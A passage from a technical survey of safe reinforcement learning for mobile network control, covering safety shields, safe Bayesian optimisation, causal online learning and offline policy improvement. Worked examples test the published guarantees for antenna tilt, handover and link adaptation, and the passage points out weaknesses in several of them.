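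More data would not correct a poor choice of features. Suppose a move carries a 2% risk at quiet times and a 16% risk at busy times, and quiet and busy times are equally common. A model that leaves out traffic load estimates the risk at 9% at all times, so the shield allows the move even when the network is busy. The transitions also come from a simulator, so the model inherits the simulator's errors.

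The formula can be wrong too. One of the paper's examples is meant to require that an antenna never overshoots, which means sending its signal too far into other cells. But the formula contains ◇¬osHigh, which requires only that overshooting is not high at some point. An antenna that overshot on every day but one would satisfy it. Another formula is meant to forbid signal quality, coverage and interference from all being bad together, but it requires all three to always be good. A model checker only proves that the formula holds as written, so an operator needs someone who can read it.

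Nikou and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated city network with 21 cells and 2,000 users. For the formula that requires all three KPIs to be good, the share of safe states rose from 76% without the shield to 81.6% with it, so almost a fifth were still unsafe. In results also reported in *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou, Orlić and colleagues, 2021), the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. Total reward rose by 68.5%, but this figure is hard to interpret because both totals are positive and the stated reward formula can't produce a positive number.

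A stricter threshold would block more of the dangerous actions. The strictest would block any action with a non-zero chance of a violation, which might leave the learner with no allowed actions. If the model contains no safe path, the operator has to relax the formula, which is currently done by trial and error.

### Shields that allow for errors in the model

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with an interval. Their shield allows only policies that meet the safety requirement even if every probability takes the worst value in its interval. They prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows also meets the requirement on the real system. This guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals, which was 95% in their experiments. In three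 simulated tasks, including a media-streaming problem, their shields met the required safety level, while shields built on single estimates often missed it when data were limited.

This approach needs a large amount of data. Even 100 samples of each action in each state of a 125-state tilt model would take 37,500 decisions, or 17 years on one antenna at six decisions a day. The experiments drew their samples from a simulator. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds intervals from a fixed log instead, but an operator's log provides little information about actions that the rules never take.

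Rare failures are especially hard to rule out by testing. If a move has not cut off coverage in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its risk of doing so is still 9.5%. No finite number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that engineers know which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability.

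A shield could start with wide intervals and narrow them as the learner collects data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests this in five simulated environments. In one example, an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the learner never collects the data that might show it to be acceptable. The paper's method therefore picks a random action in 5% of steps and lets it bypass the shield. This restores exploration, but on a live network users would need protection in those steps.

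They also found that a shield has to look far enough ahead. In one environment, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. When the shield looked up to 75 steps ahead, the learner took the risky road, and 40.1% of the final policy's runs were unsafe. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, none of the runs were unsafe.

### Growing a safe region from known settings

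Safe Bayesian optimisation doesn't need a model of how the network moves between states. It assumes instead that similar settings give similar results. A Gaussian process turns this assumption into numbers: for each setting x, it gives an estimate μ(x) of the KPI and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near measured settings and grows with distance. The controller may try x only if

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h

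where h is the lowest acceptable value and β sets the width of the safety margin. The left-hand side is the lower confidence bound.

As an invented example, let the KPI be the percentage of users with coverage and h be 90. The antenna's trusted tilt is 4°, where coverage is 97%. Before any measurements, the model predicts 92% at every tilt, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The correlation between two tilts d degrees apart is exp(−d²/18), so it falls to 0.61 at three degrees. Measurements are exact, β is 2, and the controller searches only steeper tilts.

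| Readings so far | Candidate | Estimate | Standard deviation | Lower bound | May be tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 at 4° | 5° | 96.7 | 1.3 | 94.1 | Yes |
| 97 at 4° | 6° | 96.0 | 2.4 | 91.2 | Yes |
| 97 at 4° | 7° | 95.0 | 3.2 | 88.7 | No |
| Also 94 at 6° | 7° | 92.5 | 0.8 | 90.8 | Yes |
| Also 94 at 6° | 8° | 91.4 | 1.8 | 87.7 | No |
| Also 91.5 at 7° | 8° | 89.3 | 0.4 | 88.5 | No |

The controller tries 6° first because it is the more uncertain of the two permitted tilts. The reading of 94 is worse than expected and lowers the estimate for 7° from 95.0 to 92.5. Yet 7° becomes available, because its uncertainty fell by more than its estimate did. After the reading at 7°, the safe region stops growing. If coverage recovered at 10°, the controller would not detect it, because it can't reach 10° through settings already established as safe.

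SafeOpt, the standard algorithm of this kind, identifies the settings within the safe region that might be the best and those that might enlarge the region if measured. It then tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) instead enlarges the region first and then looks for the best setting.

Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, applied the approach to antenna tilt and beam width in an Ericsson simulator, using five city maps at three traffic levels each. The method starts from settings that operators already know are safe, so the trusted policy's usual settings could be the starting point. It also borrows ten data points from the antenna whose past behaviour is most similar, and gives them less weight than readings from the antenna being tuned. With a well-matched antenna,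 it found the best tilt about seven trials sooner than the standard method, which would save a week at one trial a day. The gain for beam width was small, and borrowing from a poorly matched antenna neither helped nor harmed.

### How wide the margin has to be

The protection depends on β. In the tilt example, a β of 3 would put the lower bound for 6° at 88.8, so the controller could try only 5°. According to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, most analyses use

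β_t = B + R √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here R measures the noise in the readings, γ is the most information about the KPI that the readings so far could have provided, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. B is an upper limit on the norm of the KPI function, and this norm grows as the function becomes larger or more irregular. Engineers have no obvious way to find B for a real antenna.

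In practice, researchers usually pick a fixed value for β. Castell Blasco and Bouton set it to 2 because that balanced trying new settings against using good ones. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with β at 2, and it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of the runs. The model's assumptions about smoothness were correct in this test, so SafeOpt could do worse on a real network. The failure rate depends on the function, so this result doesn't predict the rate for antennas, but it shows that a fixed β doesn't guarantee safety.

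The proposed algorithm's safety depends on a limit that engineers can understand more easily, the maximum rate at which the KPI can change from one setting to the next. If coverage can fall by at most 3 points per degree, an exact reading of 97 at 4° guarantees at least 94 at 5° and 91 at 6°. The algorithm can certify those two settings as safe, but not 7°, where coverage could be as low as 88. The operator has to know the limit beforehand, because measuring it would mean trying settings that might be unsafe. A tall building, for example, could make coverage drop much faster at one tilt than at others.

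### Causal online learning

Safe Bayesian optimisation needs at least one safe setting to start from. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) presents COL, a method that instead infers the starting region from monitoring data. COL is for cloud RANs, in which much of the base station runs as software on shared servers. A setting counts as safe if the network meets its specification with probability at least p over a fixed period after the setting is applied.

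Monitoring data can mislead because settings depend on traffic under the operator's rules. Suppose busy and quiet periods are equally common. With one processor core, the software meets its specification in 99% of quiet periods and 60% of busy ones. With two cores, the figures are 99.5% and 90%. The rules assign one core in nine out of ten quiet periods and two cores in nine out of ten busy ones. In the records, one core then has a 95% success rate and two cores have 91%, because one core was used mostly in quiet periods.

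COL corrects for this with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. Here the graph shows that load affects both the allocation and the result, so the method averages over load:

P(success | do(c)) = Σ_w P(success | c, w) P(w)

The expression do(c) means that someone sets the allocation to c, w is the load, and P(w) is how often that load occurs. One core now scores 79.5% and two cores score 94.8%. If p is 80%, one core is just outside the safe region, although it looks safer than two cores in the raw records.

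This inference is the passive phase. It works only for settings whose effects can be determined from the graph and the data together. If the rules had never assigned one core in a busy period, the 60% would be unknown.

In the intervention phase, COL uses the inferred probabilities and their uncertainty as the starting point for a Gaussian process. It then repeats four steps:

1. Mark as safe every setting whose estimated success probability, minus a margin, is at least p.
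2. Within this region, choose the setting with the highest ratio of uncertainty to cost.
3. Apply it, monitor the network for the specified period and check whether it met the specification.
4. Update the Gaussian process and redraw the region.

The process ends when the operator's cost budget runs out. The safe region usually grows at its edges, where uncertainty is highest, but a bad result can shrink it.

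### The theorem and its assumptions

Hammar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least q, the estimated region contains only safe settings, meaning settings that meet the specification in a given period with probability at least p. The operator chooses both p and q. On the testbed, p was 0.8 and q was 0.7, so a correctly certified setting could miss the specification in one period out of five, and the chance that the region included a setting that missed it more often could be as high as 30%.

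The proof assumes that samples are independent, that noise has a known limit, and that the difference between the true probabilities and the starting estimates satisfies the Gaussian process's smoothness assumption. It also requires the limit B, which is hard to find in practice. A second result is that the estimates converge to the true probabilities, but only if COL samples every setting infinitely often and the network doesn't change.

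The margin in the proof is √β_t standard deviations, with

β_t = 2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/(1 − q))

After ten observations, with q at 0.8 and γ at only 1, the second term alone makes the margin 134 standard deviations. With p at 0.8, even a setting with an estimated success probability of 1 would qualify only if its standard deviation were below 0.0015. The regions in the experiments grew after a few interventions, so they presumably used a narrower margin than the theorem requires. Hammar and colleagues suggest setting q to 1 to prevent all unsafe interventions, but the formula then gives an infinite margin, so no setting qualifies.

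### Evaluation in simulation and on a testbed

The simulated edge servers had two settings, processor and memory allocation, and a response-time limit of 50 milliseconds. Averaged over ten runs, COL made 6.1 unsafe interventions before its estimate of the region settled. Two constrained reinforcement learning methods each made more than 60,000 before they converged. These counts are only loosely comparable, because the constrained methods were looking for a high-reward policy and had no causal graph to work from.

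The testbed ran a complete 5G network in software on two servers, with four base stations and simulated radio links. COL started from 168 hours of monitoring data. Hammar and colleagues compared it with versions that lacked either the causal starting estimate or the safety rule. They did not run the reinforcement learning methods on the testbed because those would have needed more than 250 hours there.

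In one scenario, COL had to find processor allocations that kept throughput above 5 Mbit/s and power below 95 watts for 20 monitoring intervals of 15 seconds. Removing the safety rule led to more unsafe interventions, but removing the causal estimate made little difference. The monitoring data covered only allocations between 0.6 and 1.0 cores, but the permitted range was 0.3 to 3 cores, so COL had to learn about most of the range by intervening.

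The other scenario concerned the handover threshold, the load difference at which one cell hands a user over to its neighbour. COL had to keep the variation in packet delay below 3.75 milliseconds. The causal estimate made learning about ten times as efficient, measured by the number of unsafe interventions. But the researchers had varied the threshold throughout the 168 hours of monitoring, so the data covered its full range. An operator whose rules keep the threshold fixed would have no such data, and varying it on a live network would itself be exploration.

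### Prior knowledge and changes in the network

Each method shifts part of the risk into something that engineers have to supply before exploration begins.

| Method | Needed in advance | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reinforcement learning | A formula, recorded transitions, suitable features and bins | The abstracted model |
| Shield with probability intervals | Many samples of every action in every state, and knowledge of which transitions are possible | The real system, if the intervals and the abstraction are correct |
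| Safe Bayesian optimisation | A safe starting setting, and limits on how the KPI varies | Every setting tried, with high probability |
| Causal online learning | A causal graph, varied monitoring data, and limits on how the success probability varies | The whole estimated region, with probability q |

For tilt, safe Bayesian optimisation needs the least data, and an operator already has a safe starting setting. However, it chooses one fixed setting and does not account for how today's action affects tomorrow's options. A temporal-logic shield can account for this and can express requirements such as "never two bad periods in a row", but it needs a model of the whole process. COL's graph takes considerable engineering, and the one for the testbed has 220 variables and 367 links. Hammar and colleagues derived it from the network's design and found no conflict with the measurements in the independence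 tests they ran.

Like most of the bandit proofs, these guarantees assume that the network does not change. Suppose a transition model contains 1,000 old observations of a move, 2% of which ended in a violation, and a new office block then raises the true risk to 30%. After 100 more observations, the combined estimate is only 4.5%, so a shield with a 10% threshold keeps allowing the move. Probability intervals would not help much, because they are narrow after so many observations. Brorholt and colleagues update their shield continually but assume a fixed environment, and Nikou and colleagues leave model checking during live learning to future work.

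One simulation tested COL under rising load and changing server behaviour, which kept moving the safe region. COL adapted, but made 19.8 unsafe interventions on average, compared with 6.1 in the stable system. Changes to the network's structure, such as a new base station, can also make the causal graph wrong. Hammar and colleagues propose that operators correct the graph during maintenance or use software to infer the new links.

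In the tilt example, the Gaussian process predicts 94% coverage at 6° with no uncertainty, because it has an exact reading there. If the office block cuts that coverage to 88%, the controller will still treat 6° as safe until it measures that tilt again. The operator could discard the old readings and restart from the trusted tilt of 4°, but would first have to check that 4° is still safe.

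## Studies on logged data: improving a policy without exploring

An operator that has used rules to run a network for years already has records of the observations, the actions taken and the outcomes. Offline reinforcement learning trains a new policy on a fixed set of such records, so live users are never served by a half-trained policy. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, points out that few decision-makers would switch to the new policy if it might perform considerably worse than the old one. Research on safe policy improvement therefore looks for methods that reliably produce a policy π at least as good as the policy π_b that generated the records. The new policy must meet the requirement J(π) ≥ J(π_b) before deployment instead of during learning.

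### Estimating a policy from another policy's records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from data that another policy collected. The usual method gives more weight to the records in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would do. If actions have no after-effects, the estimate is

Ĵ(π) = (1/N) Σ [π(a_i | s_i) / π_b(a_i | s_i)] r_i

where N is the number of records, and s_i, a_i and r_i are the state, action and reward in record i. The fraction is the importance weight, the probability that the new policy π would take the recorded action divided by the probability that the trusted policy π_b took it.

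An invented example has 1,000 records of one antenna in one state. The trusted policy left the tilt alone in 900 of them, with an average reward of 100, and steepened the beam in the other 100, with an average reward of 104. The new policy always steepens the beam. Each of the 100 matching records gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and the others get zero, so the estimate of the new policy's average reward is 100 × 10 × 104 / 1,000 = 104. For a policy that steepens the beam half the time, the weights are 5 for the records where the beam was steepened and 0.56 for the others, and the estimate is 102.

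The estimate is right on average but noisy. If the trusted policy had happened to steepen the beam 110 times instead of 100, the formula would give 114.4. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N removes this error, but the estimate still uses only about 100 records. If single readings have a standard deviation of 20, the 95% margin is about 4 points either way, as large as the difference between the two actions.

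When actions have after-effects, the noise grows quickly because the weights of successive decisions multiply. Only one run in 1,000 would contain three steepening moves in a row, and it would get a weight of 1,000. According to *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), the data these methods need grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

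The direct method instead fits a model that predicts reward from state and action, then averages the model's predictions over the new policy's actions. Its estimates vary less, but they are wrong wherever the model is wrong, which is most likely for actions with few records.

### A test on real tilt records

In *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization*, Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere (2020) tried both methods on 309,435 records from operating 4G networks. An existing rule had controlled the tilt in these networks and usually left it unchanged. The state consisted of two risk scores, one for coverage and one for capacity. They trained neural networks on 70% of the records, tested them on the rest and repeated this for five random splits. They measured performance as a loss, so lower is better.

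On the full test data, the rule scored −0.0001, the policy trained with importance weights −0.025 and the policy trained with the direct method −0.103. Most of these data recorded unchanged tilts, so the researchers also built a test set in which all three actions were equally common. On that set the scores were −0.079, −0.104 and −0.138, in the same order, with standard deviations of about 0.03 for the two learned policies. The importance-weighted policy's lead over the rule is therefore within the noise, while the direct method's lead is about two standard deviations. The researchers attribute the direct method's advantage to its lower variance, which matters because random traffic and user movement make the measured losses very noisy.

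The size of these improvements is hard to interpret. The published test formula divides the sum of weighted losses by the number of matching records, not by their total weight. If the rule took an action 10% of the time and that action lowers the loss by 0.01, the action would score −0.1, ten times its real effect. Also, no one ran the learned policies on the network.

### When the rule never varies

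Importance weighting fails completely if the trusted policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. If the rules never steepen the beam in some state, the probability in the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. In practice, no record matches the new policy, so the sum is zero regardless of what steepening the beam would do. Collecting more records under the same rules would not help. The direct method still returns a number, but it extrapolates from other states or actions, and the result can't be checked against the log.

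Real logs contain some variation, because engineers change thresholds and different regions use different rules. But this variation can be misleading if it depends on traffic, as the processor allocations did in the cloud RAN example. Averaging over traffic can correct for this, but only if the log records traffic.

This is the argument for allowing some live exploration. Suppose an operator with 1,000 cells lets the controller override the rules at random in 2% of decisions, split equally between the two other tilt moves. If each cell makes six decisions a day and a particular state accounts for 1% of all decisions, collecting 100 records of each alternative in that state takes about 167 days. Over that time, 200 of the 10,000 decisions in the state depart from the rules, and a conservative exploration budget could limit the harm from those 200 decisions.

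An algorithm that chooses its own trials can use them more efficiently. *Learning Optimal Antenna Tilt Control Policies* (2022) treats learning from existing data and learning from actively gathered data as two versions of one problem. For each version, it derives the minimum number of samples any algorithm needs to identify a nearly optimal policy at a given confidence, and presents algorithms that reach this limit.

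### Copying the trusted policy where data are scarce

The simplest way to learn offline is to estimate a model from the records and compute the best policy for that model. This often fails because some actions have few records. If the rules steepened the beam twice in some state and both happened to go well, the model assigns a good result a probability of 1, and the new policy always steepens the beam there. Laroche and colleagues saw this in a simulated grid with 25 positions, where the simple method beat the trusted policy on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from a very large log.

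Their alternative is Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), which departs from the trusted policy only where the log contains enough evidence. It has five steps:

1. Count how often each pair of state and action occurs in the log.
2. Mark every pair with no more than m records as uncertain, where m is a threshold that the engineer chooses.
3. Estimate a model of the network from the records, with average rewards and the frequency of each transition.
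4. In each state, give every uncertain action the same probability as the trusted policy does. Give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the values under this new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

In the following invented state, m is 30.

| Tilt action | Trusted policy | Records | Estimated value | New policy |
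|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 70% | 140 | −1.8 | 0% |
| Steeper | 20% | 40 | −1.7 | 90% |
| Shallower | 10% | 20 | −1.5 | 10% |

The shallower tilt has the best estimated performance, but from only 20 records, so SPIBB keeps its probability at 10%. SPIBB gives the other 90% to the steeper tilt, the better of the two well-recorded actions. If the trusted policy had always left the tilt alone, the other two actions would have had no records and a probability of zero, and SPIBB would have returned the trusted policy unchanged. SPIBB cannot improve on a policy that never varies its action in a given state unless it also uses records from similar states.

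A variant of SPIBB may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it, so it can drop an action that looks bad even when there is little evidence. It has no guarantee, but it usually did better than the original SPIBB in Laroche and colleagues' experiments. They repeated the experiments 100,000 times with fresh logs and looked at the average of the worst 1% of results. On randomly generated problems where the trusted policy was already very good, only the two SPIBB versions avoided large losses. With a poor trusted policy and a small log, both were too cautious, and simpler methods improved the policy more.

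SPIBB needs the trusted policy's action probabilities. An operator that has only logged data can estimate these probabilities from it, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for this case.

### The bound and what it requires

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy satisfies J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ. In the form given by Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, the permitted loss is

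ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] √[(2/m) ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)] − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b)]

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible size of the total discounted reward, and Ĵ is performance in the estimated model. The first term allows for errors in that model, and it grows with the number of states and the weight given to later rewards. The second term is the improvement the model predicts, which offsets the first. Quadrupling m halves the first term, but a larger m leaves fewer actions free to change, so the predicted improvement shrinks too.

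For realistic logs, the bound is far too loose to be useful. Wienhöft and colleagues consider a problem with 100 states, four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1. To keep ζ at 0.1 without counting on any predicted improvement, the formula requires about 100 million records of each state-action pair. They derive a tighter bound by treating a move with many possible outcomes as a series of moves with two outcomes each, but it still requires more than 10 million. An operator with 10,000 cells and six tilt decisions a day in each would need 183 years to record all 400 pairs 10 million times each, even if every pair were equally common. With m = 100, the first term of the original formula is about 100, although no two policies in this problem can differ in value by more than 2.

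Researchers therefore set m by experiment, and the evidence that it protects the network comes from experience rather than proof. Knowledge of the network's structure can reduce the data requirement. Simão shows that algorithms need orders of magnitude fewer records if each part of the state depends on only a few others. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) also uses known structure to learn from less data. In tilt control, for example, the current tilt and the action determine the next tilt exactly, so the algorithm doesn't need to estimate it.

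The bound also compares the new policy only with the trusted one, so if the trusted policy sometimes cuts off coverage, SPIBB may copy that behaviour. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* computes a shield from the same log and applies it to the trusted policy as well as the new one, so that SPIBB cannot copy the actions the shield blocks. In the largest of its four benchmarks, a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of results with the shield were better than the average without it. But engineers have to specify in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions can occur.

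### SPIBB on antenna tilt

Vannella and colleagues applied a neural-network version of SPIBB in the 21-cell tilt simulation described earlier. Their two trusted policies were an operator's existing rules and the half-trained deep Q-network, and they collected up to 500 records with each. They tried thresholds from 5 to 300 and repeated each experiment 20 times. The following results are for 100 records and a threshold of 100.

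| Policy | Average reward | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Half-trained learner | −0.327 | −0.448 |
| SPIBB on the learner's records | −0.278 | −0.399 |
| Operator's rules | −0.219 | −0.309 |
| SPIBB on the rules' records | −0.151 | −0.224 |
| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.211 |

SPIBB closed 87% of the gap between the rules and the best policy, and 26% of the gap between the half-trained learner and the best policy. The worst cell's reward also improved, from −0.626 under the rules to presumably −0.295 under SPIBB. The paper gives the SPIBB figure as 0.295, but rewards in this study are negative and the best policy scored −0.295.

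One hundred records are fewer than five decisions per cell, or less than a day of operation at four-hour intervals. Such a large gain from so little data is surprising, especially because practically no action can pass a threshold of 100 records if each record counts at most once. SPIBB should therefore have copied the rules everywhere. Two details of the published method may explain why it did not. First, tilt states vary continuously, so the method has to count records from similar states, but the printed formula adds up distances, which gives a record from a very different state more weight than one from the same state. Second, the final policy picks actions at random, with probabilities based on their estimated values, instead of copying the rules' probabilities for uncertain actions, and the proof for SPIBB doesn't cover such a policy.

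The comparison lacks an ordinary offline learner trained on the same records, so it does not show how much of the gain came from copying the rules. The simulator also reset all tilts at random at the start of each 20-step episode. A real network starts from tilts that engineers have already tuned, which leaves less room for improvement.

The choice of threshold mattered most when the training records came from the operator's rules. SPIBB trained on the half-trained learner's records beat that learner at every threshold, but its results were unstable when it was trained on the rules' records, especially for the worst cell. Vannella and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rules are nearly deterministic, so the log covers few alternatives. An operator's own records would probably have the same weakness.

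### Handover tuning

Ericsson researchers have since applied offline learning to handover, the transfer of a moving phone from one cell to the next. A phone requests a handover when the neighbouring cell's signal has exceeded its current cell's by a certain margin for a short time. Operators can adjust this margin for each pair of cells. Phones switch too early if the margin is too small, and may lose the connection or bounce back, but if it is too large they stay on a fading signal until it fails. The existing rule counts both kinds of problem, giving more weight to the more serious ones, and moves the margin by one decibel when one kind outweighs the other by more than about 1% of handovers.

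In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization*, Alizadeh, Giovanidis and colleagues (2025) estimate that learning this task on a live network would take several months, because each setting has to stay in place for tens of minutes before the operator can judge it. They trained two offline methods on records from a detailed simulator. The first, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. The second, a decision transformer, is a sequence model related to those behind chatbots. It predicts the next action from recent history and a target for the total reward.

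In tests at 25 and 85 km/h, two speeds absent from the training data, the gains over the rule depended on the traffic load.

| Method | Load seen in training | New load |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | +7% | +4% |
| Decision transformer | +4% | −1% |

The percentages refer to a reward calculated from the rate of handover problems, so 7% does not mean 7% fewer dropped calls. The results also varied widely between runs. For the 7% gain, the average reward rose from 44.3 to 47.6, with standard deviations of 10.1 and 15.8.

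Conservative Q-learning succeeded only after the researchers cleaned the data by hand. Some simulated runs had no failures only because they lasted just 300 seconds, and the method overrated the settings used in them. In the training scenarios, it scored 10.3% below the rule when trained on all the records and 0.2% above it after the researchers removed those runs. Unlike SPIBB, neither method copies the rule where data are scarce, so only testing would have stopped an operator from deploying the worse version.

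The logs were also much more varied than an operator's would be. Alizadeh and colleagues collected records from the rule and from three other policies, one that chose at random, one that always raised the margin and one that always lowered it. On a live network, those three policies would have caused early and late handovers throughout the data collection. But the same records can serve several goals. When the researchers added a penalty for large margins to the reward, they retrained the decision transformer without new data, and it scored 2.6% above the rule.

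### Link adaptation and other wireless tasks

*Offline Reinforcement Learning and Sequence Modeling for Downlink Link Adaptation* (Peri, Russo and colleagues, 2024) trained three offline methods on about 400,000 simulated transmissions. All three reached an average throughput of about 16.1 Mbit/s per user, compared with 14.8 for the existing rule at its usual error target of 10%. With a target of 30%, the rule reached 15.5 Mbit/s, which reduces the offline methods' advantage from about 9% to 4%.

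The records came from a deep Q-network that had already learned the task by exploring in the simulator and itself reached 16.0 Mbit/s. A simple program that only imitated its choices did as well as the three offline methods. The experiment therefore shows that offline training can preserve a good policy, but not that it can learn one from the records of a mediocre rule. Peri and colleagues describe collecting sufficiently varied data on a live network without harming service as an open problem.

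*CORE* (Zu, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) studies offline learning for wireless control, using records produced by simple rules. Two of its three tasks used real hardware. The method groups similar states, treats the action with the highest reward in each group as expert behaviour, and adds a bonus to the reward of records that resemble that behaviour.

In one task, a small battery-powered computer decided how much image processing to hand over to a server. Zu and colleagues collected 50,000 records with a greedy rule based on the battery level and another 50,000 with a round-robin rule, which takes each option in turn. Conservative Q-learning earned a total reward of −188 when trained on the greedy records and −127 when trained on the round-robin ones. Adding CORE improved these figures to −182 and −125. Switching to the round-robin records therefore raised the reward of Conservative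 Q-learning by about 60, while adding CORE raised it by at most 6. Zu and colleagues think the round-robin records were probably better because they cover the actions more evenly.

Their other hardware test used two software-defined radios that communicated over Wi-Fi. For seven days, a round-robin rule cycled through eight channels and produced 153,400 records. The policy that CORE learned from them delivered 80% of packets at the faster of two sending rates, significantly more than three other offline methods. The study gives no comparison with an ordinary channel-selection rule. The round-robin rule provides excellent coverage because it keeps using bad channels. This is harmless between two laboratory radios, but on a mobile network it would amount to constant exploration.

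### What the records leave out

Only one of the radio studies described here, the one with 309,435 tilt records, used logs from an operating mobile network. The SPIBB, handover and link-adaptation studies used simulated logs, which contain the simulator's errors and which the researchers could make as varied as they needed. These simulator studies show that the algorithms can learn from a fixed set of records, but not that an operator's records are good enough to learn from.

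Even a complete log goes out of date when something like a new office block changes the network. Testing on held-out records does not reveal this if the records were split at random, as in the 4G study, because the test records are then as old as the training records. Training on older records and testing on the newest would be a better check. An operator could also discard the old records, but fewer actions would then pass SPIBB's threshold, and the new policy would copy the rules more often.

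Interference between cells is another source of error, because every neighbouring cell followed the old rules when the log was recorded. If all cells switch to the new policy at once, each may receive interference that the log does not contain, so an estimate that was accurate for one cell can be wrong for the whole network. Switching a few cells at a time keeps conditions closer to those in the log and can expose errors before they affect many users. The new policy's first live decisions also produce records of actions that the old rules seldom or never took.

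## Simulator experiments: a shield that chooses between learner and trusted policy

A policy trained on logs still has to make its first live decisions, and one that keeps learning has to explore as well. Aumayr and colleagues designed a tilt controller for such a learner and tested it in a simulator. They posted the paper in December 2020 and last revised it in October 2021. The same five researchers describe the design in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Antenna Tilt Optimisation using Shielding and Multiple Baselines* (Feghhi, Aumayr and colleagues, 2020). A shield stands between the antenna and all the policies that propose changes to it, and each decision takes four steps:

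1. Every learner and every trusted policy receives the state of the cell and proposes a tilt change.
2. The shield collects the proposals, and a replaceable module, the safety logic, selects one.
3. The shield applies the selected action to the antenna.
4. The shield reports the outcome to all the learners and trusted policies, along with the action it actually executed.

The two trusted policies were an operator's existing tilt rules and a neural network trained offline on records of past tilt changes. Having more than one trusted policy can help because each may be reliable in only part of the network. The learner was either a deep Q-network or an actor-critic method, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The same learned policy made a separate decision for each cell.

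The report in step 4 keeps the learner from attributing rewards to actions that weren't executed. Suppose the learner proposes a steeper tilt, the shield leaves the tilt alone, and the reward is −0.255. Without the report, the learner would record −0.255 as the result of steepening the tilt. After many such records, steepening the tilt would look as good as leaving it alone, even if it really earns −0.365. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises logging both the proposed and the executed action in network slicing, and training the value estimates on the executed one.

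Even with accurate records, the learner gets no information about a blocked action, so it may keep proposing that action indefinitely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* concludes that this type of shield has to stay active after learning ends.

### Selection by predicted KPIs

The first of the two selection rules, the state predictor, is a neural network trained before the learner starts. It takes the three risk scores, the current tilt and a proposed tilt change, and predicts the three risk scores after the change. The shield runs it once for each proposal and executes the action with the best predicted KPIs. Feghhi and colleagues trained it on simulator data with randomised settings. They report that a version trained on data from a real network performed similarly well, though they give no accuracy figures for either.

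The rule has no safety margin, so prediction errors can make the shield choose the learner's action when it is worse. Suppose the true reward is −0.25 for the trusted policy's action and −0.30 for the learner's, and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The shield then picks the learner's action 24% of the time. If the learner's predicted reward had to be at least 0.10 higher, this would drop to about 2%. But the same margin would also block a learner's action that is truly better by 0.05 about three times out of four.

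The predictor also limits what the learner can discover. If the predictor underrates steeper tilts, the shield keeps rejecting them, so the system doesn't collect measurements that could correct the error. The reward in this simulation also depends only on the three scores the predictor forecasts, so a program that ran the predictor on all three possible moves could choose the best immediate one without a learner. The learner is useful where experience has made it more accurate than the predictor, but the shield still follows the predictor in those cases.

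### Handover by probability

The second rule, the k-shield, makes no predictions. At each decision it follows the trusted policy with probability k and the learner otherwise. At first k is close to 1. After every w episodes, the shield compares the average reward of the latest w episodes with that of the w before them:

k ← max(0, k − d) if the average has not fallen; otherwise k stays the same

Feghhi and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.2 for d, and 2 and 5 for w. The results differed very little, and they chose d = 0.1 and w = 2. If k starts at 1, the learner needs ten successful comparisons to gain full control. With one comparison every two episodes, that takes at least 20 episodes, plus two at the start as a baseline for the first comparison. Their test episodes lasted 20 decisions each, so with one decision every four hours, 20 episodes would take 67 days.

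This comparison has a serious weakness because it measures the mixture of learner and trusted policy against its own past instead of against the trusted policy. An invented example uses the earlier figures of −0.219 for an operator's rules and −0.327 for a half-trained learner. It assumes that the learner never improves and, for simplicity, that there are no random fluctuations or after-effects.

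| Episodes | k | Average reward | Change from the previous two episodes | k afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.0 | −0.219 | No comparison yet | 1.0 |
| 3–4 | 1.0 | −0.219 | None | 0.9 |
| 5–6 | 0.9 | −0.230 | Worse | 0.9 |
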